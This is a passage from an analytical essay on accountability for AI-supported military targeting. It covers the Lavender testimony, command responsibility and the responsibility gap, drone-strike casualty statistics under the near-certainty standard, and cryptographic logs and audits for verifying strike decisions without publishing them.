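Part of the dispute is factual, and some outside evidence on that part favours the officers. The Guardian found a recording of an early 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 explained how his team had found new Hamas members by comparing people with a group of known ones. That is hard to reconcile with the military flatly denying that it uses prediction, unless it meant something narrow by "identifies". The lecture does not support the claims about 20 seconds, the error rate or the permitted civilian deaths.

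The two accounts of the human check do not strictly contradict each other, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A spokesperson could truthfully quote the same directive whether analysts spent two hours on a name or twenty seconds, so the quotation is very weak evidence of how long they spent. The officers' testimony is better evidence about practice because they admitted to conduct that reflects badly on themselves. But it comes from six anonymous people who knew their own units and chose to speak to a magazine critical of the war, so it cannot establish how common the practice was.

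The Israeli military has not released the stored approvals, which could show whether officers reviewed targets carefully or approved them with little scrutiny. Nor has it announced any penalty connected with how its officers used Lavender. It acted quickly after drone strikes killed seven employees of the charity World Central Kitchen on 1 April 2024, publishing a summary of its findings and dismissing two officers within four days. Most of the dead were foreigners, their employer had coordinated the convoy's movements with the military, and several allied governments were demanding an answer. Few families in Gaza have similar support from an employer or foreign governments.

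### What a court would need to know

No one stood trial in any of these four cases. Full publication might not have changed that, because a criminal court has to establish what people knew as well as what they did.

**Command responsibility.** A commander can be guilty of crimes he neither committed nor ordered. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must prove that subordinates under his effective control committed a crime, that he knew or "should have known" about it, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to have it investigated. They need evidence of who controlled whom, which warnings reached the commander, and what he did about them.

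Suppose the commander in the hypothetical strike received a weekly table showing that his officers approved eighty recommendations a shift and that one in ten of those later proved wrong. A prosecutor could argue that he should have known his unit was attacking civilians unlawfully. That argument would be much weaker if nobody had collected the figures. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test, which required the commander to have had information that put him on notice. Under a strict reading of that test, a headquarters benefits from keeping poor statistics, although the judges also held that a commander may not deliberately avoid finding out.

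The main objection to relying on command responsibility is that it requires a crime by somebody else. Software cannot commit one, and an officer who honestly believes a false label usually has not either, because most war crimes involving attacks on civilians require intent. Whether recklessness is enough remains disputed, so it matters that the UN experts used that word about Minab. If senior commanders overrode warnings about old data, a prosecutor might charge them for their own decisions instead. However, the UN mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

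American military law also has a less serious offence, dereliction of duty, which covers neglect as well as wilful failure. A prosecutor has to show that the accused had a particular duty and knew or should have known of it. This would be fairly simple if a written rule required an officer to check the date of the newest image, but harder if the policy only called for "appropriate" judgement, because lawyers could dispute what the duty was. Military authorities often prefer administrative penalties anyway. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them, reasoning that they had not hit a hospital on purpose.

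**The responsibility gap.** The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, there may be nobody to blame. The programmer could not predict what a learning machine would do and may have warned the buyer of that. The commander who sent it out did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine that did. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

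Critics reply that a commander who knowingly accepted the risk is responsible for the result. Someone who releases a dangerous animal in a street is responsible for the bites even though they did not choose the victims, and a commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon seems to be in a similar position. Sparrow anticipated a version of this reply and answered that the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its particular choices. His argument is strongest for machines much more autonomous than most weapons now in use.

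It fits decision-support systems poorly, because an officer approves each target. With these systems the danger may be the opposite, that an officer who has forty seconds to review a high-confidence label takes the blame for decisions that engineers and commanders made. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

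**State liability.** In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war committed with autonomous weapons, even when nobody intended or could have foreseen them. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. The families would have to show whose weapon it was, what harm it caused, and that the law forbids that kind of harm, but they would not have to prove what was in an officer's mind. In 2022 she proposed a broader scheme under which states would also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks and from ordinary weapons, which would cover a case like the invented strike.

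This would have been much easier to satisfy in Minab than any criminal standard, because what remains secret is mostly how the error happened. In principle, states already owe compensation for violations of the laws of war. The main difficulty is that they would have to accept a body that could order them to pay, and the states that carry out most air strikes have the least reason to do so. Relatives of the Minab victims are suing the United States in Iran, and the first hearing took place in Tehran on 24 November 2026, according to ABC Color. A judgment there would be very hard to enforce against a government that has not admitted the strike. Iran's vice-president for legal affairs has spoken of proceedings in the United States and four European countries, Báo Gia Lai reports, but a foreign state's military acts usually enjoy immunity in other countries' courts.

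A second objection applies even if states do agree. A government that must pay regardless of fault can pay without explaining anything. The families in the invented strike would receive money, which they may badly need, while the year-old picture stayed in the database for the next officer to use. Crootof's scheme would therefore work best alongside a duty to investigate. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of Minab, Orenstein (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict itself requires taking the strike seriously, to learn from it and prevent the next failure.

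## Whether written rules restrain conduct that outsiders cannot check

A duty to investigate is itself a written rule, and armed forces would carry it out mostly in secret. Researchers disagree about how much such rules achieve. Some think having to write down reasons improves a decision even if only colleagues read them. Others think organisations adopt rules mainly to satisfy outsiders and then keep working much as before.

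### The case for secret reasons

In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), Deeks argues that officials should give reasons for classified decisions even when nobody outside the executive branch will read them. Her argument has roughly three premises:

1. To write reasons, an official has to gather facts, compare options and spend time on the decision.
2. The colleagues who read the reasons can push back. They may criticise a weak reason, carry out the order slowly or leak it, and an official who often writes poor ones will damage her reputation.
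3. Written reasons affect later decisions, because colleagues expect officials to treat similar cases alike and the document may one day become public.

In the hypothetical strike, an officer who had to write down why she thought the building was a command post might have noticed that she had no recent image of it.

Deeks compares giving reasons in secret with giving none, and she accepts that public reasons are almost always better. She thinks giving reasons matters more in secret work because so little else restrains it. If an agency issues a public rule without explaining it, somebody will sue, but nobody can object to a secret decision they never hear about.

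Deeks concedes that a duty to give reasons can be a weak restraint, because those who read the reasons may share the writer's assumptions or feel unable to object. For several years American officials relied on secret Justice Department memos approving harsh interrogation, until a new head of the office that wrote them found the legal analysis careless and withdrew them. Officials can present a phrase copied from the statute as a reason, while the government assures the public that it reasons carefully. Deeks also concedes that a general does not have to explain his orders to his majors, so she expects the duty to work best where civilians take part.

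### Rules adopted for appearances

The theory of decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does, goes back to a 1977 article by the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, credits them with inspiring decades of research on rules that organisations adopt under outside pressure and that do not match their internal needs. The reasoning is as follows:

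1. An organisation needs support from outsiders and can win it by adopting rules they approve of.
2. Following the rules costs time and money and may get in the way of the work.
3. Outsiders can see the rules much more easily than the work.
4. The organisation therefore has a good reason to adopt the rules but little reason to change how it works.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, so an organisation can pass by keeping its paperwork in order. A defence ministry might therefore pass an audit of its AI committees even if the auditors never examined a strike.

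Decoupling can occur without dishonesty. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons, some intentionally and others without anyone planning it. GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI council had stopped meeting because its staff were busy with other work, which looks more like an unplanned gap.

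Deeks and the decoupling theorists are partly discussing different rules. Deeks defends rules that require one person to write a reason and another to read it. The decoupling theorists' argument is strongest against rules that require neither, which include most published AI principles.

### Two ways a rule can fail

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation does not follow its own rule, from means–ends decoupling, in which it follows the rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose.

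Suppose a ministry requires officers to open the newest image of a building before approving a strike that its software has recommended. In one operations centre, officers with eighty recommendations to clear usually approve them without opening the image. This is policy–practice decoupling. The Israeli officers who described checking targets in 20 seconds, despite the military's directives, alleged something similar. A second centre has means–ends decoupling. A log would show full compliance because every officer opens the newest image, but the newest one in the system is a year old.

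Wijen thinks means–ends decoupling is especially common where observers have trouble seeing what people do, connecting it to results and measuring those results. He writes about voluntary environmental and labour standards for companies. Some studies of these standards found improvements, while others found small, zero or even negative effects.

He also argues that reducing one form of decoupling can worsen the other. To stop cheating, rule-makers write concrete, uniform rules, but these fit varied situations badly. A requirement that every image be less than 24 hours old would be easy to check and would have caught the year-old picture, but it would be far too lax for a moving vehicle and needlessly strict for a runway. A rule calling for "appropriate" judgement would suit both targets but be hard to check.

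### The near-certainty standard

American drone strikes in Pakistan allow a partial test of the two views, because outsiders could count the dead without seeing government files. In a speech on 23 May 2013, President Obama said the United States would strike outside recognised war zones only with "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", had tolerated some civilian deaths. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) lists three further conditions: the target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the right person.

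The public knew the standard but not the procedure for applying it, which was in a top secret document called the Presidential Policy Guidance. The government released the document only after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. One passage, which Deeks quotes, required officials to explain why a strike on anyone other than an identified "high value" target was necessary for American policy. This is the kind of secret reason she recommends. The files on individual strikes stayed secret, so outsiders still could not tell whether officials had given any reasons or whether those reasons were good.

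Before a strike, analysts assessed the intelligence, an intelligence officer presented it to a commander, software estimated the likely harm to civilians, and a lawyer advised. Raman and colleagues write that the stricter standard led to closer scrutiny of the officer's assessment, the harm estimate and the legal advice. It also required officials to positively identify a target, whereas earlier they had sometimes relied on behaviour that only looked like a terrorist's.

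Even a standard of near certainty depends on what officials can see. In January 2015 a U.S. strike killed Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian, both of whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. U.S. officials did not know the two men were in the house. They may have followed the standard and still killed people it was supposed to protect.

### Civilian deaths before and after

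The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London news organisation, kept a public list of the strikes. According to its figures, archived by Airwars, 371 strikes in Pakistan before Obama's speech killed between 416 and 953 civilians, while 42 strikes after it killed between none and six. Most of the decline came before the speech, so comparing the two totals exaggerates the announcement's effect. The civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer concluded that the stricter limits had an effect "only at the margins". The Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* argues that such critics use the wrong date, because officials had applied the standard for about two years before Obama announced it.

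The researchers took the midpoint between the Bureau's lowest and highest death figures for each strike and added these up by month. They then fitted one trend line to the months before July 2011 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at that date. If other influences change gradually, as this method (called regression discontinuity) assumes, a sudden drop when a policy starts is probably an effect of the policy.

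| Strikes in Pakistan | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilian deaths, by midpoint | 607 | 90 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Average civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Average share of the dead who were combatants | 69% | 95% |

Raman and colleagues estimate that the policy prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. They also ran a simulation that gave each later strike a death toll drawn at random from Obama's earlier strikes. Assuming that the later strikes would otherwise have been as deadly as the earlier ones, they calculate that the policy saved 320 civilians in all.

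These estimates are less secure than they look. When the researchers widened the period around July 2011 from 22 months to 48, the estimated drop shrank to between eight and ten deaths a month. The most cautious version of each calculation falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the figures for individual strikes show no sudden drop. The preprint also gives inconsistent strike counts, 351 in its text and 430 in its table.

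The choice of date is a bigger problem. No public document says when officials began applying the standard. The researchers chose July 2011 partly from interviews with officials who had carried out the policy and partly by searching the casualty figures for a break in the trend. If a date is chosen because deaths fell sharply then, the measured fall will be large whatever caused it. The interviews are separate evidence, but officials have an interest in crediting their own rule. The drop also looks steeper because of a CIA strike on a tribal meeting in March 2011, shortly before the chosen date, which killed at least 35 civilians, according to Airwars.

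Better drones and intelligence may also have reduced the deaths. War on the Rocks' *Precise and Popular* (2022) describes how the United States bought more capable drones, hired more analysts and linguists, and got better at locating and identifying militants. Raman and colleagues respond that better equipment still kills civilians under a lax standard. That is plausible, but it doesn't separate the rule's effect from that of the equipment. Their stronger argument is that equipment improves gradually while deaths fell suddenly, though this depends on having the right date.

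Fewer strikes cannot explain the whole decline, because deaths per strike also fell. Militants may have changed their habits, or the United States may have run out of senior leaders to attack. The researchers found no matching jump in combatant deaths or in the number of strikes, which counts somewhat against both explanations. But they had no usable comparison country because the data for Afghanistan were too poor, so other events of 2011 could also have contributed, such as the crisis in relations with Pakistan after American forces killed Osama bin Laden there in May.

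The fall in deaths is much better established than its cause. If the rule did cause it, that counts against the view that organisations adopt rules for show, because a standard that stayed secret for two years could not have impressed the public. But officials were also under outside pressure. A United Nations expert had criticised the strikes in 2010, and journalists were publishing death tolls. Obama later said that "the noise, attention, fuss probably keeps powerful officials or agencies on their toes". The case therefore supports combining a strict internal rule with outsiders who can measure the results. It is weaker support for Deeks's particular claim, because nobody can separate the effect of writing down reasons from the effect of a higher threshold.

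### Official and independent counts

On 1 July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. The summary covers January 2009 to the end of 2015 and leaves out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It reports that 473 strikes killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants.

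Every major independent count of civilian deaths was higher. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gives 380 to 801. Mother Jones' *The Obama Administration Finally Revealed How Many Civilians Have Died in Drone Strikes* (2016) cites 247 to 294 from New America, a Washington research institute. Zenko's *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* (2016) averages several groups' figures to get 474, but this total includes the Bush years, so it is not directly comparable.

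The Bureau and the government roughly agreed on how many people had died, with minimums of 2,753 and 2,436. They disagreed mainly about how many of the dead were civilians, who make up about 14 percent of the Bureau's minimum and 3 percent of the government's.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. ODNI's definition of a non-combatant excluded anyone who belonged to a group fighting the United States, was taking a direct part in hostilities, or was otherwise a lawful target in national self-defence. Even for an unarmed person, giving orders within a group or performing soldier-like functions for it could count as evidence of membership. A journalist who heard from neighbours that a man was a shopkeeper would probably record him as a civilian, while an analyst with his intercepted calls might record him as a combatant. ODNI denied treating every man of military age near a target as a combatant,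 and said it counted people as non-combatants when it had too little evidence to decide.

The two sides also had different evidence. The government had drone video, intercepted messages and informants, and it warned that terrorist groups planted false stories in the local press. Outsiders relied mostly on news reports but sometimes reached the sites. The Bureau's field researchers found that 12 strikes had killed 57 civilians, and Associated Press reporters found that ten strikes had killed 56 civilians and 138 militants. A 2009 strike in Yemen killed 41 civilians at a camp, and a leaked diplomatic cable suggested that the Americans did not know civilians had died.

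The government may have known things about the dead that journalists could not learn, but it did not always know who they were. CIA records leaked to the news agency McClatchy listed some of them only as "other militants". Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, said of such reports, "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks."

Nobody could settle the dispute from the published figures. The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) objected that the government had not explained any individual strikes. Airwars argued that the official count seemed to omit both the 35 deaths at the tribal meeting and the 41 in Yemen. Those 76 deaths exceed the government's lower figure but not its upper one, so the totals alone cannot prove the omission. A list giving the date, place and death toll of each strike would have let outsiders check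 whether these deaths were counted.

There was good reason to want such a list. In June 2011 John Brennan, then Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, said that drone strikes had killed no civilians since August 2010. According to the campaign group Reprieve, leaked documents show that the CIA had recorded at least one civilian casualty in April 2011. The CIA's internal record was still far below the Bureau's count of at least 45, but it was more accurate than Brennan's public statement.

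### How the reporting duty ended

Obama signed an executive order requiring a new summary of strikes and deaths by 1 May each year, and his administration published the 2016 figures just before he left office. *Obama's covert drone war in numbers* (2017), from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that insiders attributed the release to pressure from the Bureau and similar groups. According to Airwars, the official figures showed 53 strikes and one non-combatant death, while the Bureau had counted 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths.

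The Trump administration ignored the May 2018 deadline, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump cancels report on civilian deaths in drone strikes* (2019). On 6 March 2019 the president abolished the reporting requirement. The White House's *Revocation of Reporting Requirement* pointed out that Congress already required the Secretary of Defense to report civilian casualties each year, and the administration called the extra summary superfluous. But Just Security noted that Congress's law did not cover CIA strikes, combatant deaths or the total number of strikes. The Secretary could also keep the report from the public by certifying that publication would threaten national security.

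The withdrawal was a small test of Deeks's argument. A 2017 law requires the president to tell Congress about changes in the rules for using force and to give the legal, factual and policy reasons for them. Deeks presents it as a good example of how such duties improve decisions. The White House (2019) sent the withdrawal order to congressional leaders under that law, with a letter citing the reports that Congress already required. Critics could easily show that those reports covered less, but the reporting duty still ended, because Obama had created it by executive order and his successor could revoke it by signing another.

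### From drone strikes to AI-supported targeting

None of these studies examined a policy on military AI, so they apply to one only by analogy. Outsiders can count deaths from AI-supported strikes much as they did in Pakistan, by interviewing survivors and comparing news reports, but they usually can't tell which strikes software helped to plan. The Bureau's list contained only drone strikes, so a change in the monthly death toll was some evidence about drone policy. In a larger war, the same aircraft may drop the same bomb whether an analyst or a program first suggested the target.

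Suppose the ministry secretly introduced its image rule in July and civilian deaths halved in August. The rule might have worked, but engineers might also have installed a better model, commanders might have ordered fewer strikes, or families might have fled the area. Outsiders would not know when the rule or the new model came into use. Even Raman and colleagues, who could question officials, had trouble establishing one date.

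Civilian deaths are also harder to interpret in an ordinary war. Under the near-certainty standard, any civilian death suggested that something had gone wrong. The law of war permits an attack that planners expect to kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, so a death does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule. Journalists could also research many of the US strikes in Pakistan individually, because there were only about five a month before July 2011 and three afterwards. They could not do that for thousands of targets in a few weeks.

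An accurate death toll still leaves out some of the harm. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes research that used mobile phone data from Yemen and found that even drone strikes that killed no civilians drove many from their homes.

Deeks's argument also fits some targeting decisions better than others. An officer with forty seconds per recommendation has no time to write a useful reason. Senior officials have more time when they decide what confidence score the software must assign a building before listing it, how many recommendations an officer should clear in a shift, or when a new version of the model may go into service. They make such decisions rarely, civilians and lawyers can take part, and each decision affects many strikes. Requiring these officials to write reasons would add little work and could do considerable good.

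Someone would need the internal records to find out whether a written rule restrained conduct. An inspector could compare units that adopted a rule in July with units that adopted it in October, and check whether officers opened more images, rejected more recommendations and killed fewer civilians. That comparison would be better than any the drone researchers could make, because the inspector would know the dates and which strikes involved software.

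## Methods for proving compliance without publishing the records

An inspector who compares two units has to trust records that the ministry keeps and could change, and the public has to trust the inspector. Cryptography can reduce the trust both need, because it can make later changes to a secret file detectable, and sometimes prove a fact about the file, without revealing it.

### Commitments and tamper-evident logs

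A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to make two different files with the same code.

A hash alone doesn't always keep a record secret, because an enemy may be able to guess the contents. If a record held only a target number and the word "approved" or "rejected", the enemy could hash every combination and see which code matched. The owner of the record therefore adds a long random string before hashing:

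code = H(record ‖ random string)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. The result is a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare to a document in a sealed envelope. Outsiders can hold the code without learning what is in the file. If the owner later gives them the file and the random string, they can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

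A tamper-evident log extends this to a whole series of records. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, the system calculates each code from the new record and the previous code:

h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ record 5)

Anyone who alters record 3 changes h₃ and therefore every later code. A Merkle tree gives similar protection. The system hashes each record, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code, the root, remains. With 1,000 records, an inspector needs only about ten other codes to check that a particular record belongs under the root, without seeing the other 999 records.

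Both methods fail if only the owner holds the records and codes, because the owner can then alter a record and recalculate all the codes after it. *Mandato* therefore uses an outside service to timestamp the root at intervals. The owner could still give different roots to different people, so those people need a way to compare what they received. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, as a standard that includes such consistency checks.

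### The invented strike in a tamper-evident log

Suppose the targeting software in the invented strike had kept a log of this kind:

1. The officer approves the strike at 14:07:52. The system saves the decision record, including the date of the newest image and how long she had it open. It hashes each item separately with its own random string, then combines the results into one code for the decision.
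2. At midnight the system calculates a root from the codes of all that day's decisions.
3. The ministry sends the root to parliament's audit office, which records the date. The audit office can't tell from the root what the ministry attacked, or even how many decisions its officers made.
4. A year later an inspector asks for the file. The ministry hands over the record, the random strings and the few codes that connect the record to the root.
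5. The inspector recalculates the root and compares it with the one in the audit office.

If someone has changed the image's date from the previous year to the morning of the strike, the two roots will differ. Because the system hashed the items separately, the ministry could also tell the families the date and let them check it against the root without showing them the image.

A match shows that the record existed by midnight and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was accurate. If the database gave the wrong date for the image, the log will preserve that error.

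The ministry can also lose or destroy the file. If the Dutch air force had lodged labelled codes for its videos of Hawija in 2015, the commission could have used them to show that the flight the next morning took place and that the publicity montage was not the original recording. It could not have used them to find the missing video. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could punish an owner who can't open a commitment and assume the worst about the missing file. American civil courts can already make a similar assumption when a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side.

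### A sealed record of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the arms-control researchers Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed using sealed records to enforce a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Inspecting the weapons would not be enough, because a state might make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous by changing its software, and proving that no autonomous option exists is "virtually impossible". Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted to verify after an attack that a person had ordered it.

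The operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and identity codes from the physical keys that the operator and the commander need to use the weapon. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are public knowledge, would store the record's hash and the time of the command. Inspectors from an international treaty body would collect the hashes on regular visits. A hacker who broke into their database would find only "strings of gibberish".

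A second glass box on the weapon would log when the weapon fired and receive the console's code. If the console's timestamp was later than the weapon's, the command could not have caused the shot. In a dispute, the treaty body could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

A match would give the treaty body good evidence that somebody at a registered console ordered the attack before the weapon fired. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove who gave the order. The system would also do little to show whether the order was sensible. The officer in the hypothetical strike would pass because she did give a command. The video might show her glancing at the screen, but the sealed record covers only a limited period before the command, and the proposal does not specify how long.

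The proposed treaty would separately require commanders to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An examiner applying that standard to the video might well find the officer at fault, but the hash would show only that nobody had edited the video. Gubrud and Altmann call their design a "conceptual sketch" and report no prototype. They argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, together with routine inspections and states' own intelligence, should be enough to deter violations.

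### Proof that software followed its rule

Kroll and colleagues wanted people to be able to check that an authority had applied its announced rule to their own case, even if parts of the rule had to stay secret. Before making any decisions, the authority would publish a commitment to its decision software. For each case, it would publish commitments to the data and the outcome, then a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed data, produces the committed outcome. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

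The article's main example is the lottery through which the United States awards about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. In the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year, programming errors at first produced incorrect results. The software also took its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same result. In the redesign, the State Department would commit to its software in advance and combine random numbers from several sources, some of them outside its control. Each applicant could then check that the department had followed the procedure, and a court could order it to reveal what it had committed to. The article outlines this redesign but does not build it, and acknowledges that the methods can be inefficient for some uses.

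A defence ministry could use the same approach to prove that the software that labelled the building was the version its lawyers had reviewed. That would be useful when engineers update a model every few weeks. But the proof would still succeed if the picture were a year old, because it shows only that the software processed its data correctly. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, raised a similar objection to Kroll and colleagues, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. The officer's own decision is even harder to verify this way, since nobody can commit to a person's judgement in advance and run it again.

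### Secret surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed for American courts. Judges can order technology companies to hand over customers' data, and they often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget about the seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent.

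In the proposed system, a judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it supplies. The public can then check that each logged request matches an order without learning who is under surveillance. The prototype proves fairly simple facts, for example that the email address in the agency's request is the one the judge approved, but it can't prove that the judge was right to approve it.

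The courts would also publish totals using secure multiparty computation, a way for several parties to calculate a result without showing one another their figures. Suppose one judge has issued seven orders and another has issued four. The first splits 7 into 52, −31 and −14 and sends one number to each of three appeals courts. The second does the same with 4, splitting it into −20, 9 and 15. Each court adds the two numbers it received, and the results, 32, −22 and 1, add up to the total of 11 orders. No single court can tell how many orders either judge issued. The proposed design uses twelve appeals courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve is uncompromised.

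Frankle and colleagues built and timed the main parts. With 1,000 simulated judges, the courts' share of computing a total took less than 20 seconds. The proofs took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create and less than half a second to check. The test of the totals used random data and simulated all the parties on one computer. In MIT CSAIL's announcement (2018), Smith hoped that court administrators would take up the idea once the "proof of concept becomes reality".

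The design would suit a military strike if the targeting cell, the legal office and the air unit each logged their own part, because a mission with no matching approval would stand out. The check would be weaker than in the courts, however, because all three offices may answer to the same commander, whereas a judge belongs to a different branch of government from the agency asking for data.

### Recent proposals for military AI

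*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that militaries should stop relying on self-verification and let several parties inspect model weights, code, training data and logs. These inspections would reveal a great deal, and Marijan thinks such extensive audits will probably happen only inside armed forces.

Proposals based on special hardware would require less disclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that could sign a certificate stating that a particular model produced a particular output from particular inputs, and reports that a limited version already exists. The certificate would serve much the same purpose as the zero-knowledge proof of Kroll and colleagues, but anyone relying on it would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chip.

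*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests, more speculatively, that chips in military drones could verify which limits on behaviour their software contains. It would be hard to prevent an army from swapping out the chip when a conflict began. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a state could stop the verification at any time. Two rivals might still keep it going if both wanted it and each could retaliate by stopping if the other did.

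Wei and Shu put the logs in a state-owned software layer, which protects the military against its supplier. This would not help outsiders unless the military also deposited the roots with someone else.

### What a random sample can catch

Even with a sealed log, an inspector may not have time to read every file. Suppose a log contains 1,000 decisions, 20 of them violations, and the inspector reads 100 chosen at random. The probability that all 100 are compliant is

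(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 0.12

with one fraction for each violation that the sample misses. The inspector therefore has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Invented case | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 20 violations in the log, sample of 100 | 88% |
| 20 violations in the log, sample of 200 | 99% |
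| 5 violations in the log, sample of 100 | 41% |
| 20 violations in the log, sample of 100, but the inspector recognises only half of those she reads | 64% |
| 10 violations in the log and 10 never logged, sample of 100 | 66% |
| All 20 never logged, sample of any size | 0% |

The ministry must not choose the sample or be able to predict it, so it should lodge the root before the sample is drawn. Kroll and colleagues recommend combining random numbers from several parties who don't trust one another, because the result is unpredictable if even one of them chooses honestly.

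In the last row of the table, the log contains 980 decisions, all compliant. The inspector could read every one and correctly report that she had found no violations. Every hash would match, because cryptography protects only the decisions that someone has entered in the log.

### Decisions that nobody logged

According to *Mandato*, an auditor can verify the log's "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". This guarantee can cover the removal of entries, but not actions that never passed through the system. Frankle and colleagues state that technology alone cannot make a log correspond to real events. Frankle and colleagues' system would not detect an agency and a company conspiring to log nothing. They would rely on a judge to notice the missing entries when the data appeared as evidence at a trial, but military strikes seldom lead to trials.

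The military could make it harder to skip the log. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a completed action produces a signed receipt, which the system can require before it allows the next action. If mission-planning software could not load a target without a receipt from the approval system, an officer could not leave out the log entry by accident. She could still bypass the software, for instance by radioing the coordinates to a pilot.

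Counting munitions provides an independent check on the strike log. Suppose an air base starts the month with 1,400 guided bombs, receives 300 and finishes with 650, so 1,050 have left its stores. The log accounts for 980, and other paperwork shows that 40 went to an ally or fell harmlessly into the sea, leaving 30 unexplained. Nuclear inspectors use similar arithmetic to look for missing uranium and plutonium. The count doesn't identify the missing strikes, and poor bookkeeping could also explain the gap. Nor does it show whether AI was involved, since a bomb leaves the store in the same way whether a person or software suggested the target. For that, the log would have to cover all strikes and state whether AI was used in each. An inspector could then compare those entries with the targeting software's usage data.

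An inspector could also test the log against strikes that outsiders have observed. Journalists and groups such as Airwars could give her a list of dates and places, and she could check that each strike has an entry. If 20 of 1,000 strikes were missing from the log and outsiders had documented 100 of the 1,000 at random, the chance of exposing at least one omission would again be about 88 percent. But their list would not be random. Reporters hear more about strikes in towns than in deserts, and officials may log a strike more carefully if they know that people saw it. The inspector would also have to rule out that an ally or the enemy carried out the attack.

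False entries are a problem too. Kroll and colleagues point out that a dishonest visa office could add invented applicants to its lottery and give their places to favourites. A military unit could similarly add fictitious, perfectly documented decisions to make its record look better. Comparing the log with flights and munitions would also help expose these entries.

### Auditors, delayed release and published totals

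Cleared auditors can read the whole file and question the officer without needing cryptography, so they are best placed to judge whether her reasoning was sound. Their conclusion is still an opinion, and they can't prove it to a public that isn't allowed to see the evidence. They may also lack the legal power to see every file, or receive an edited file without knowing it. A sealed log would help them detect the edits.

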